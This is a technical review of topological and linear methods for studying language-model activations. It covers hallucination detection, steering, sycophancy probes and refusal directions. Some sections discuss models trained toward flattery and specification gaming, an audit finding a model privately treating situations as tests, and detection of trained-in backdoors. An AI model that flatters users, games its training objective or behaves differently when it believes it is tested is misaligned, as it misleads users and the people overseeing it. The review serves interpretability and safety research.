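An appendix to *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* treats the attention heads in the last 15 layers as a cloud of points, one per head. For a text of *T* tokens, each point's coordinates are the head's *T* × *T* attention weights. The total length of the H0 bars, which the paper calls fragmentation, averaged 2.3 for common facts, 2.8 for true but surprising ones, 8.1 for plausible fabrications and 12.4 for obvious ones. The mean lifetime of loops fell instead, from 4.7 for common facts to 0.3 for obvious fabrications.

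These differences are large, but the paper reports only averages, not the spread or a score for individual responses. The categories also describe the questions rather than the responses. If a user asks about a made-up syndrome and the model correctly replies that it does not exist, the response still belongs to the fabrication category. The heads may therefore be reacting to an unfamiliar name rather than to fabrication.

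Length is a confound here too. If two heads differ by a similar amount at every token, the distance between them grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so longer texts look more fragmented. In the paper's main experiment, ranking by response length alone placed an unanswerable question above an answerable one 63% of the time. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because stretching the cloud should also lengthen the loops, and the loops were shorter.

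The published totals are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the paper, has 480 heads in its last 15 layers, so a total of 2.3 would mean that the average bar was only 0.005 long. Two heads that put all their attention on different tokens at even one position are at least 1.4 apart. The calculation probably included a rescaling step that the paper leaves out.

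*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* uses the model's uncertainty about each next token as its main signal and does not rely on this test. That signal achieved a ranking score of 75.7% and added about 2.4% overhead to running the model.

### Steps of reasoning as points

In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models via Topological Data Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build a point cloud from the reasoning a model writes before answering. A separate language model converts each step into a vector, so the cloud contains none of the reasoning model's own activations and cannot reveal a mode that leaves no trace in the text.

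The study compares prompting a model for a single line of reasoning, a tree of alternatives, and a graph in which alternatives can merge again. With GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy was 67%, 75.5% and 79% respectively, and the average number of loops was 0.08, 0.27 and 0.70. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy is higher when everything a model explores, taken together, has more complex topology.

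However, the prompting method affects both quantities. Trees and graphs produce more steps, and so more points. The analysis also adds information about each step's position to its vector, using a different formula for each method, so some of the difference in shape comes from the formulas. With GPT-3.5-turbo on the broad MMLU test, linear reasoning had the fewest loops and the highest accuracy.

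Li and colleagues found that loops predicted accuracy less well than the number of tokens or the time taken. Along the path that led to the final answer, the correlation reversed, and shorter reasoning with fewer loops was more often correct.

### Hallucination and attention graphs

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for a topological measure of single responses. Its method, TOHA, applies when a model answers from a text in the prompt. TOHA treats all tokens as points and sets the distance between two tokens to 1 minus the attention between them. It then sets all distances within the prompt to zero, so the prompt becomes a single component. Each response token adds one H0 bar, which is as long as the edge connecting that token to the rest.

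The score is the total bar length divided by the number of response tokens. If three response tokens join through edges with attention 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the bars are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 long and the score is 0.3. A high score means that the response is only weakly tied to the prompt. Without the division, longer responses would automatically score higher. Length may still affect the score, because attention tends to spread more thinly in longer texts. Response length is not among the paper's eight baselines.

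TOHA uses up to ten attention heads, chosen because they separate a small set of labelled examples well. Across five models, its ranking score was 0.77 to 0.96 on two datasets of short questions, but only 0.56 to 0.69 on summaries. Guessing would score 0.5. TOHA beat all eight baselines in many comparisons, but not all. On one set of summaries, for example, Mistral 7B's uncertainty about its next tokens scored 0.71 and TOHA scored 0.66.

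The score depends on the choice of graph. When Bazarova and colleagues used the spanning tree of all the tokens, including the distances within the prompt, the score on conversational questions fell from about 0.9 to between 0.60 and 0.75. On long answers it fell to 0.38 or less, which is worse than guessing.

Many of the selected heads are copying heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. When there is nothing to copy, such a head tends to attend to the first token instead, and Bazarova and colleagues saw this more often in hallucinated responses. The first token is part of the prompt, so strong attention to it would lower the score. This behaviour can therefore explain why hallucinated responses score higher only if a head attends less strongly to the first token than to text it can copy. A version of TOHA that needs no labelled examples used the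 four strongest copying heads. It kept nearly all of TOHA's accuracy for Llama-2-7B but lost about a tenth for Mistral 7B.

TOHA measures how far a response departs from the prompt, so it would be a poor detector of sycophancy. A model that repeats a user's false claim is copying from the prompt, so its answer would probably receive a low score and look well grounded. A correct objection would contain more new material and might look like a hallucination.

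Other methods use attention graphs without persistent homology. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes one that uses a graph's spectrum, a set of numbers that reflect how well connected the graph is. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025), Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues train a neural network on graphs that combine attention with activations. They prove that the network can reproduce earlier attention-based rules, and they report better results than other leading methods on several benchmarks. Attention graphs contain useful information about hallucination, but a persistence diagram is only one way to extract it. Samaga and colleagues say the main limitation of their zigzag detector, described earlier, is the computation that long passages require.

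### Steering with similar questions

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. The vector is usually the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples (the next section examines this method). *TIPS* uses topology to choose the examples. For each ill-posed question, it finds the training questions whose seven numbers are most similar to that question's, some that the model answered directly and some where it asked for clarification or declined to answer. The steering vector for that question is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

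The test used only questions to which the unsteered model had given an unacceptable answer. GPT-4.1 judged whether the steered model acknowledged the problem. The steered models did so in 51% of cases, averaged over two models and two datasets, compared with 27% for a baseline that steers through seven neurons. The results varied a lot between runs. For Qwen3.5-9B on AmbigQA, the average was 35% with a standard deviation of 21 points.

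The comparison does not isolate the effect of topology, because *TIPS* changes all the coordinates and chooses a new direction for each question, while the baseline changes only seven coordinates and always uses the same direction. A better control would make the same kind of change as *TIPS*, but with examples chosen at random or matched by length. If the seven numbers mainly reflect length, matching by length might work just as well.

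Steering may also create the behaviour that a researcher wants to avoid. In one of the paper's successful examples, the steered model replies that it is "not familiar with the term 'type' in this context". That is a reasonable request for clarification if the question is ambiguous, but it would be evasive if the question were clear. The evaluation does not measure how often steering produces such replies to clear questions.

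### From a diagram to a steering vector

*Topological Steering* compares the last-token activations of harmful requests, which models usually refuse, with those of harmless instructions. It computes an H0 diagram for each group and matches the bars between them. It keeps the long bars from the harmful group that have no close match and, for each one, recovers the activations in the corresponding component just before it merges with another. It then takes the difference between each component's average and the average of the nearest harmless activations, and combines these differences into a steering vector.

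The diagram contributes less to this than the name suggests. Recovering the members of a component is essentially single-linkage clustering. The bottleneck matching limits only the largest gap, so many matchings can be equally good and a bar's partner may be arbitrary. The version selected in the paper also gave every component the same weight, however long its bar.

The paper first measures how well the vector separates the two groups on held-out prompts. The score is the distance between the group averages along the vector, divided by the standard deviation of the two groups combined. It cannot exceed 2 when the groups are the same size. In five of the six models, the ordinary difference of averages already scored 1.95 to 1.98, and the topological vector added between 0.001 and 0.018. For each model, the paper chose whichever of 13 layers gave the topological vector its largest advantage,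 so a small positive difference was likely even without a real effect.

Gemma-2-9B was the exception, with its score rising from 0.50 to 1.25, so choosing components may help when the ordinary difference works badly. But the ordinary difference could have worked badly because a few coordinates had very high variance. Standardising the coordinates first would show whether topology was necessary.

The effect on behaviour, tested with Llama-3.1-8B, is hard to interpret. The vector points from harmless requests towards those the model refuses, so adding it should make refusals more common. Instead, the share of answers that the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 rated unsafe rose from 51% to 69%. The share rated unsafe by the HarmBench benchmark's classifier rose from 1% to 2.9%, and the share containing no refusal phrase rose from 2.9% to 3.8%. There were 104 test prompts, so the last two increases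 amount to two responses and one response.

Llama Guard's ratings are doubtful. The unsteered model used a refusal phrase in about 97% of its answers, yet the classifier rated half of them unsafe. It may have been reacting to the requests rather than the answers. The paper also used these classifiers' results to select the final settings. It compared the steered model only with the unsteered one, so an ordinary steering vector, or even a random one of the same length, might have had a similar effect. The paper does not claim to outperform the best non-topological methods.

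### Training with a spanning tree

In *Topology-Enhanced Alignment for Large Language Models*, Pan, Xu and Peng (2026) change a model's weights instead. During fine-tuning on example conversations, they represent each prompt by its average activation in the last layer and each reference answer by the average of its input embeddings. They find the minimum spanning tree of all the points in a batch and keep the edges that connect a prompt to an answer. An extra term in the training loss rewards the model when its activations move from prompt to answer in the direction of such an edge.

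An edge may connect a prompt to the answer to a different prompt. The prompt and answer vectors also come from opposite ends of the network and can differ greatly in length. If the two groups were far apart, the tree would contain only one edge between them, so the extra term would affect only one prompt in the batch.

The paper compares several ways to choose the target answer, using Qwen2.5-7B. A separate model, trained to predict human preferences, scored the results.

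| Target answer | Preference score | Win rate against ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 64.2 | – |
| Random | 64.6 | 50.8% |
| The prompt's own | 66.1 | 53.2% |
| Nearest to the prompt | 66.8 | 55.6% |
| Connected by a tree edge | 67.8 | 58.4% |

Most of the gain does not require the tree, since the nearest answer provides 2.6 of the 3.6 points. The remaining point could be real, but each figure comes from a single training run. Pan and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the test prompts, which does not measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

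Their second method adds a term to preference training, in which a model learns to favour better answers over worse ones. The standard version is called Topological Preference Optimization but does not use persistent homology. It groups prompts by topic with k-means and gives each topic its own direction. This raised the score on RewardBench, a test of preference judgements, from 84.5 to 87.2. A version that uses a spanning tree reached 87.4. It also raised the share of harmless answers from 93.5% to 94.1%, while the score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, fell from 8.81 to 8.80.

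### Does shape cause behaviour?

These interventions use topology to select examples or directions, then change the model by shifting its activations or updating its weights. They do not show that topology itself changes a response's mode.

Neither steering method changes the shape of the activations at the layer where it acts. *TIPS* adds the same vector to every token of a question, and *Topological Steering* adds the same vector to the last token of every prompt. As explained earlier, such a shift does not alter the persistence diagram. If the model then behaves differently, the cause is the activations' position, not their shape at that layer. Later layers could still turn the shift into a change of shape.

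Shape can also change with little visible effect on behaviour, as it did in the base models that Malhotra and colleagues fine-tuned.

A direct test would change the shape of a cloud of activations while keeping its average fixed, for example by moving the activations of evasive answers towards or away from their average. If this changed the answers more than random movements of the same size did, that would be evidence that the shape itself affects the answers.

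## Are sycophancy and evasion separate regions, or directions that a linear probe finds?

Most of what researchers know about the geometry of sycophancy and refusal comes from linear probes and steering vectors rather than topology. Researchers use these tools to look for a direction along which activations shift when the behaviour occurs. They usually find one, though different forms of the same behaviour sometimes have different directions. Evidence that a behaviour occupies its own region, separated by a gap from other activations, is much rarer. The clearest case is a cluster of refusals in the last layer of a small model.

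### A ring, a disc and a small shift

Suppose that candid answers fill a disc of radius 1 and sycophantic answers lie on a ring of radius 3 around it. Both groups have the same average, so the usual steering vector, the difference between the averages, is zero. By symmetry, logistic regression finds no direction either and does no better than guessing. Even the best straight line classifies only about 70% of the answers correctly. With enough points, persistent homology detects the gap between the groups. The pooled cloud has a loop that lasts until the joining distance reaches about 2, the width of the gap, and H0 has a bar of about the same length.

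Real answers could form such a pattern if sycophancy shifted activations towards whatever the user believes. Agreeing with a left-wing user might shift the activation one way and agreeing with a right-wing user the opposite way, so sycophantic answers would surround the neutral ones. A flat boundary cannot separate a ring from the points inside it, but a classifier that also receives each point's squared distance from the centre separates the two groups perfectly, so a researcher with labels would not need topology.

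A linear classifier can detect a small shift of the average that H0 misses. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, the classifier almost never erred, although H0 showed no gap. Which tool works on a real mode therefore depends on how large the shift is compared with the other variation in the cloud, and on whether the behaviour always shifts activations the same way.

### Two kinds of sycophancy

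*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* tests whether factual and opinion sycophancy share a direction. GPT-5-mini wrote 3,000 conversations of each kind in which the user pushes back against the assistant's first reply. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B produced the next reply, and GPT-5 labelled it. The final datasets have 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples of each kind, with the same average length. The researchers trained a linear probe on one kind and tested it on both. The table gives the ranking scores, where guessing scores 0.5.

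| Model | Probe trained on | Score on factual | Score on opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma | opinion | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama | factual | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama | opinion | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Steering with the difference between the average sycophantic and non-sycophantic activations supported the same conclusion. In Gemma, the vectors for factual and opinion sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and either one could steer both behaviours. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11. The opinion vector changed Llama's rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 percentage points, but steering either kind of sycophancy with the other's vector changed its rate by only 11 to 19 points. Sycophancy can therefore be roughly one direction in one model and two in another.

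The direction that best separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic activations held 84.7% of the total variance in Llama, compared with 0.1% in Gemma. Most of the variance along Llama's direction probably has a source other than sycophancy, such as a coordinate with unusually large values, so the figure does not show that PCA would find sycophancy without labels. The datasets have at most 2,000 examples, and Llama's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so a flat boundary can separate almost any labelling of the examples used to fit it. Also, if one dominant direction separated both kinds of sycophancy, the two steering vectors should have pointed in similar directions, but they did not.

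The direction also depends on how researchers build the contrast. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compares three ways of computing a vector from replies in which a model gives in to a user. The most effective way used replies with an added sentence of agreement or disagreement, such as an apology for the mistake. A vector built this way may partly encode the language of agreement.

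Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave Llama-3-8B both sides of 25 topics. On seven topics, including cats versus dogs, the model tended to agree with whichever side the user took. Steering towards disagreement reduced agreement with the user's statements on these topics by 89%, and agreement with facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. The steering vector therefore suppresses agreement in general, although it suppresses sycophantic agreement much more.

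Buchan also reports that sycophantic and factual agreement occupy distinct subspaces. The alignment between the two groups' main directions was 0.15, on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. This is weak evidence for separate regions, because the comparison rests on 14 sycophantic statements and roughly six facts. The activations were measured before the model answered, so repeating a statement gives the same activation and adds no data. The two groups also cover different subjects, and activations for statements about tea and coffee would probably vary in different directions from those for statements about vaccines and the Moon landing, whatever kind of agreement the statements received.

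### The "islands" of deception

*Mechanistic Origins of Specification Gaming*, an anonymous conference submission, makes a stronger claim, describing deceptive strategies as "isolated topological islands". The researchers trained three versions of a Qwen-3 model: one on ordinary preference data, one to favour long answers and one to favour flattery. They averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens of a text. A linear probe distinguished the three versions perfectly at layer 6 of 36.

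Their answers were almost indistinguishable. On the paper's sycophancy scale, the ordinary version averaged 0.408 and the flattery version 0.407. The long-answer version wrote only about 1% more than the ordinary one. The paper interprets this as evidence of an objective that does not affect behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the training barely changed the behaviour and the probe identifies which copy of the model produced an activation. Comparing two copies trained on the same ordinary data with different random seeds would show how far apart copies lie even without a difference in training data.

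The main evidence for separate regions is a graph that connects every layer-6 activation to its 10 nearest neighbours. No path led from the ordinary version to either of the others, even with 40 neighbours. But a path did join the flattery and long-answer versions, so the graph isolates only the ordinary version and puts the two supposedly separate strategies in one connected group. The paper adds that half of this path runs through the ordinary version's territory. If that means the path passes through the ordinary version's activations, they are connected to the other two versions, which contradicts the first result.

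The paper's other measure, the Wasserstein-2 distance, cannot establish a gap between two clouds, because it can be large even when they overlap. It is the smallest root-mean-square distance that points can move to turn one cloud into the other. At layer 6 it is largest between the flattery and long-answer versions, at 0.082, although their centres are the closest pair.

The scales don't match either, because the Wasserstein-2 distance between two clouds is never smaller than the distance between their centres. The paper reports that the centres of the two gaming versions are 7.25 apart, and that they are 14.3 and 21.1 from the centre of the ordinary version. The Wasserstein calculation presumably used rescaled activations or projections.

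Those three distances also undermine the claim that flattery and verbosity have independent directions. The paper reports an angle of 85° between the two directions, measured from the ordinary version. The gaming versions' centres are 14.3 and 21.1 from the ordinary version's centre, so an 85° angle would put them about 24.5 apart. They are 7.25 apart, which implies an angle of about 8°.

Removing a single direction, the one from the ordinary version's average to the flattery version's, removed 87% of the variance at layer 6, and paths between all three versions appeared. The "islands" were therefore mostly a large shift along one line, which is what a linear probe is designed to find. Adding this direction to the ordinary model raised the sycophancy score slightly, from 0.422 to 0.455, but adding twice as much made the text incoherent.

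### Refusal and the first word

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions, far from parallel, that could each steer refusal. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a similar variety of directions for a different behaviour, declining to answer factual questions. The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 of 784 questions correctly, refused 147 and got 402 wrong. Kazei recorded the activation at the end of each question, before the answer began.

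PCA, which uses no labels, reduced the 2,048 coordinates to two. At layer 14 the refusals were mixed with the other answers, but at layer 28, the last layer, they formed a distinct cluster. A trained probe also distinguished refusals from wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier that used only the question's text. Refusal is therefore the best example so far of a behaviour that stands out without labels.

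However, the cluster may mainly reflect the word the model is about to produce. Nearly all the refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the ten tokens that the probe's direction promoted most were all forms of "as". Last-layer activations are only one step from the next-token prediction, so answers with the same first word should lie close together there. Evasive answers that opened in many different ways might not form a cluster.

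The effects of steering support this reading. A push of 0.9 times the activation's usual length made 97% of the wrong answers begin with a refusal phrase, but only 30% became refusals, and the rest went on to answer the question. Forcing the model to start with the phrase, without changing its activations, had about the same effect.

These refusals are also not evasion in the sense used here, because the questions all concerned events after the model's training data ended, so it probably did not know the answers. When Kazei pushed hard in the opposite direction, 77% of the refusals became wrong answers.

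Different methods can find different directions separating the same two groups, so several refusal directions do not imply several refusal regions. Three directions, each found in a different way, could all trigger the refusal phrase, although the angles between them were 50° to 81°. In Kazei's data, the directions given by a probe and by a difference of averages were 63° apart. If the averages of two groups differ by 1 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1, and by 5 in another with a standard deviation of 10, the difference of averages points mostly along the second coordinate. The best linear classifier relies almost entirely on the first, because the groups hardly overlap there, so the two directions are about 79° apart.

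### Conversations and hallucination regimes

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) compared refusal, sycophancy and hallucination in simulated conversations with three open models. For each behaviour, it measured the angle between the average activation when the behaviour occurred and the average when it did not, at the first token of each answer. The angles were 34° to 67° for refusal, 15° to 28° for sycophancy and 6° to 14° for hallucination. These angles do not show how widely the activations spread around each average, so even the large angles for refusal do not establish a gap between activations with the behaviour and those without it.

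To measure persistence, Simhi and colleagues added the probability that a behaviour present in one turn would recur in the next to the probability that an absent behaviour would stay absent. If earlier turns had no influence, the sum would be 1. It averaged nearly 1.6 for refusal, 1.14 and 1.33 on the two sycophancy datasets, and about 1.1 for hallucination. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the sum had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the angle. Simhi and colleagues conclude that gaps in activation space trap a model in its current behaviour.

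The persistence may also have come from the experiment's design. Consecutive questions in each conversation were similar, so a model that refused one would probably refuse the next even without memory of it. When the researchers shuffled the topics, the angles remained but much of the persistence disappeared. In another test, they kept the question fixed and varied the preceding behaviour. For Llama, this gave sums of 1.17 and 1.05 on the two refusal datasets. The test used only questions with mixed outcomes, so it is not directly comparable, but it suggests that history has a modest effect.

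*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) comes closer to looking for unlabelled regions. Akarlar used k-means to divide the activations of 61 prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B into five clusters, which had different rates of hallucination. The clusters were not sharply separated (silhouette score 0.26), and they largely matched the categories of prompt that Akarlar had written. For example, one cluster contained only arithmetic, and another only prompts with false premises. Within each of the three largest categories, the activations did not significantly predict which prompts caused more hallucinations.

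The choice of five clusters also used information about behaviour, because five explained most of the variation in hallucination rates, although six had a higher silhouette score (0.31). The result is therefore closer to finding topics than to finding a hallucination mode.

When Akarlar sampled repeatedly from the same prompts, the model answered 27 of them correctly in some samples and hallucinated in others. The activation before the first word was the same in both cases, so no method that uses only that activation, whether a probe or a persistence diagram, could separate them.

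Akarlar's paper offers the best argument against treating modes as directions. In preliminary experiments, a probe detected hallucination with about 80% accuracy, but removing its direction did not stop the model from hallucinating. Akarlar suggests that a curved boundary surrounds a stable region of hallucination. As evidence, inserting an activation from a hallucinated answer corrupted up to 87.5% of correct answers, while inserting one from a correct answer repaired at most 33.3% of hallucinated ones. But the controls all concern repair, and without a control that inserts activations from one correct answer into another, we can't tell how much of the damage came from the intervention itself.

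### Which case do real modes resemble?

Sycophancy in these experiments looks more like a shift in average activation than a ring. Linear probes scored above 0.9 on each kind of sycophancy in both Gemma and Llama. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) also uses linear probes, fitting a logistic regression to each layer and attention head. Fay and colleagues' linear baselines also separated their conditions well. In Kazei's last layer, refusal forms a cluster that a linear probe also finds.

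Researchers may have missed other shapes, however, because they usually build pairs of examples that differ in one respect and then look for a direction. A behaviour that shifted activations in opposite directions for different users could make a probe fail, and failed probes attract little attention. Confabulation, confidently giving a wrong answer, may be such a case. Kazei found that activations in Qwen predicted whether an answer was correct at most 3 percentage points better than the question's text did. Kazei's simpler explanation is that the model attempts an answer by default and happens to lack the fact, in which case there is no separate mode to find.

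Llama's two kinds of sycophancy suggest a case in between. If a behaviour has *m* forms, each shifting activations by a distance *s* at right angles to the others, a single direction can capture a shift of *s*/√*m* for every form. That is 71% of *s* with two forms and 20% with 25. In Llama, a combined probe scored 0.92 on both kinds. As the number of forms grows, a linear probe would gradually lose power, and a method that finds separate groups could become more useful if each form were distinct enough to detect.

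### Other ways to find an unlabelled mode

Sparse autoencoders are one alternative to topology for discovering behavioural modes without labels. Unlike a persistence diagram, they provide directions that can be tested. Kazei used an autoencoder with 32,768 features, 50 of them active at a time. One feature was active in every refusal and in 49% of wrong answers. Shifting activations along that feature's direction made all 30 wrong answers in a test begin with a refusal phrase.

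But Kazei used labels to pick out that feature, so finding an unknown mode would mean searching thousands of features. In the same search, Kazei found no general feature for confabulation, only features for topic and phrasing. That absence is weak evidence, since the autoencoder captured only about half the variation in the activations. Topology would have a clearer advantage if a mode formed a ring. An autoencoder might divide the ring among several features, each active on one arc. A researcher reading those features one by one could miss the ring, while persistent homology would show it directly.

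Researchers had largely given up on studying individual neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several returned to them in 2026. Each neuron in the feed-forward part of a layer adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds, so it provides a direction without labels or a second network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do.

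Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that strongly activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, ran a smaller test of the old objection that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases.

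In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for tangled neurons. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons, counting positive and negative responses separately, have one main job. The estimate depends on how many weak responses one counts and on what qualifies as one job, and Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

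In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into the model, including backdoors, which are responses to a secret trigger. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This method of comparing neurons requires an earlier version of the model without the behaviour, so it would not reveal sycophancy that both versions shared.

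Another method translates activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe an activation in text and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented the situation as a test but did not say so in its output. Finding such cases is close to discovering a hidden mode. Training rewards descriptions that help with the reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful ones, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

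This work reflects a wider shift towards practical safety tools. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team now focuses less on decomposing whole models and more on uses such as detecting misalignment that is not stated in a model's output.

The best remaining argument for topology is that it could help a researcher decide which of a million unsorted conversations to read. Descriptions of neurons and activations help a researcher who already has a response to examine. A Mapper graph could suggest groups of conversations without a dictionary of features or a description of each activation. A fair test would compare the graph with ordinary clustering and with reading a random sample.

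## How can a real mode be told from an artefact?

Mapper has found unlabelled groups in medical and brain data, and outside evidence has supported some of them. In the best-known case, that evidence was patient survival, which was not used to build the graph. A behavioural mode also needs support from evidence that was not used to find it.

### A breast cancer subgroup

In *Topology based data analysis identifies a subgroup of breast cancers* (2011), Nicolau, Levine and Carlsson studied gene activity in tumours from Dutch patients. They removed the part of each tumour's profile that resembled healthy tissue and used the size of the remainder as the filter. *Turning numbers into shapes offers potential medical benefits* (Science News, 2011) described the resulting graph as a Y. One arm held known subgroups with mostly poor prospects, and the other held patients whom nobody had identified as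 a group. The patients in this new group made up 8% of about 300, or roughly 24 people, and none of them had died of cancer in ten years. The analysis gave the same result in two more groups totalling 134 women.

The result is convincing mainly because the only supervised step was distinguishing tumours from healthy tissue, and Nicolau and colleagues checked survival afterwards. The repetition in other patients also supports it, although 8% of 134 is only about 11 women.

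How surprising the survival figure is depends on the expected survival rate. If 75% of all patients would survive for ten years, everyone in a random group of 24 would survive about 0.1% of the time. But according to Science News, most patients in the subgroup already had a good prognosis. If their expected survival rate was 90%, all 24 would survive about 8% of the time.

The subgroup also had high activity in a gene called c-MYB. *Potential Tumor Suppressor Role for the c-Myb Oncogene in Luminal Breast Cancer* (2010) had already linked this to better survival in 147 patients from a Dutch dataset. Ranking patients by this gene's activity alone might have picked out many of the same women.

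Nicolau and colleagues call the subgroup "invisible to cluster methods". Lang Fuentes writes in a student summary, *About the Mapper algorithm and its most famous application*, that the comparison used average-linkage clustering, which scattered these tumours among several clusters. Other clustering methods might have kept them together. Lang Fuentes also lists 50 combinations of filter settings and notes that the original paper leaves many of its choices unexplained.

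A stricter replication would reuse the settings as well as the method. *A novel method for subgroup discovery in precision medicine* (2025) reports such a replication. The researchers searched for a filter, based on 222 genes, that isolated patients with poor survival in a cohort of 1,429. They then applied the same filter to an independent cohort and found a similar group. The second cohort guards against overfitting, which is a risk in this kind of search, but the search used survival data, so the group was not discovered without labels.

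### A hub in the resting brain

In *Precision dynamical mapping using topological data analysis reveals a hub-like transition state*, Saggar, Shine and colleagues (2022) applied Mapper to brain scans of ten people at rest, with about five hours of data per person. Each point was the activity of roughly 620 brain regions at one moment. The graphs had highly connected nodes near the centre, which the researchers call hubs. In the hubs, no brain network was much more active than the others, while in the outer nodes one or more networks dominated. From any outer state, the brain was more likely to move to the hub state than to another outer state.

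Saggar and colleagues built separate graphs from odd-numbered and even-numbered sessions, and both contained hubs. They also generated artificial data with the same linear properties as the scans, such as the tendency of each moment to resemble the last. The graphs of real data had significantly more nodes with over 20 connections than those of artificial data. Head movement, a common source of false findings in brain imaging, did not differ between highly connected nodes and the rest. The main results held in a second dataset of 100 people, 24 of whom were excluded for movement.

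The evidence that the hubs exist is stronger than the evidence that they act as a switch between brain states. Saggar and colleagues suggest that a hub might instead be a recovery period between states. A simpler explanation may be that a gradual path between two extremes tends to pass near the average. Measuring the transitions in the artificial data would show how much of the pattern this explains.

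The same research group later reported, in *Deconstructing the Mapper algorithm to extract richer topological and temporal features* (Haşegan, Geniesse and colleagues, 2024), that Mapper results are "highly impacted by parameter selection" and that no gold standard exists for true transitions in brain scans. Several combinations of settings did recover the expected pattern. The earlier *Towards a new approach to reveal dynamical organization of the brain* partly avoided the lack of a gold standard by using existing scans of people who had switched between tasks at known times. Mapper tracked the switches, and differences between people's graphs predicted how well they performed.

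### What each statistical test rules out

Fasy, Lecci and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence sets for persistence diagrams*, test whether a feature could result from incomplete sampling. When scale is the radius of a ball around each point, the stability theorem guarantees that if the sample is within a distance *c* of the true shape, their persistence diagrams are also within *c* of each other. They estimate a *c* large enough to cover the distance between sample and shape with, say, 95% probability. Any bar longer than 2*c* is then significant, because leaving it unmatched would count as a difference of half its length, which would exceed *c*. The shorter bars fall in a band along the diagram's diagonal.

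The null hypothesis is that the true shape has no such feature. Rejecting it rules out a sampling accident but not a confound such as language. The method assumes a smooth manifold without a boundary, and it has little power in high dimensions. In the earlier example of two modes in 4,096 dimensions, any two activations are at least about 85 apart, so any activation left out of a subsample is at least that far from it. If *c* is also about 85, only bars longer than about 170 are significant, and the cloud has no bars that long.

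Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, offer a test for individual loops. They divide each loop's death by its birth to get a ratio π, then transform the ratios so that the average matches a fixed value. In their experiments, the transformed values for random loops always followed nearly the same curve, a left-skewed Gumbel distribution, whatever process had produced the points. For a Vietoris-Rips filtration, this gives

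*p* = exp(−0.56 × ln π / *G*),

where *G* is the geometric mean of ln π over all the loops.

Suppose a cloud has 1,000 loops and *G* = 0.05, so a typical loop dies at about 1.05 times its birth scale. A loop with a death-to-birth ratio of 1.5 has a *p*-value of about 0.01, so about ten of 1,000 random loops would have a ratio at least that high. To be significant after correction for 1,000 tests, a loop needs a ratio of about 2.4.

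The test's null hypothesis is that the loop is one of the many that random points produce. Bobrowski and Skraba present the universal curve as a conjecture, supported by simulations and real data such as image patches and audio recordings. The test does not cover connected components (H0), so it cannot assess a mode that forms a separate cluster.

Label permutation suits groups that the researcher defined in advance. *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (2013) describes a version for two sets of persistence diagrams. The analyst shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. Rejecting it rules out chance as the explanation for the difference, but not confounds. With three diagrams per group, the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.1, because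 six diagrams can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways. The diagrams must also come from separate samples, unlike Fay and colleagues' overlapping batches.

A permutation test fails when Mapper itself created the groups. Suppose we draw 1,000 points from a single Gaussian cloud and cut the cloud in half across its longest axis. The averages of the halves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart along that axis, while the averages of two random halves typically differ by about 0.06. The test therefore gives a highly significant result even though there is only one population.

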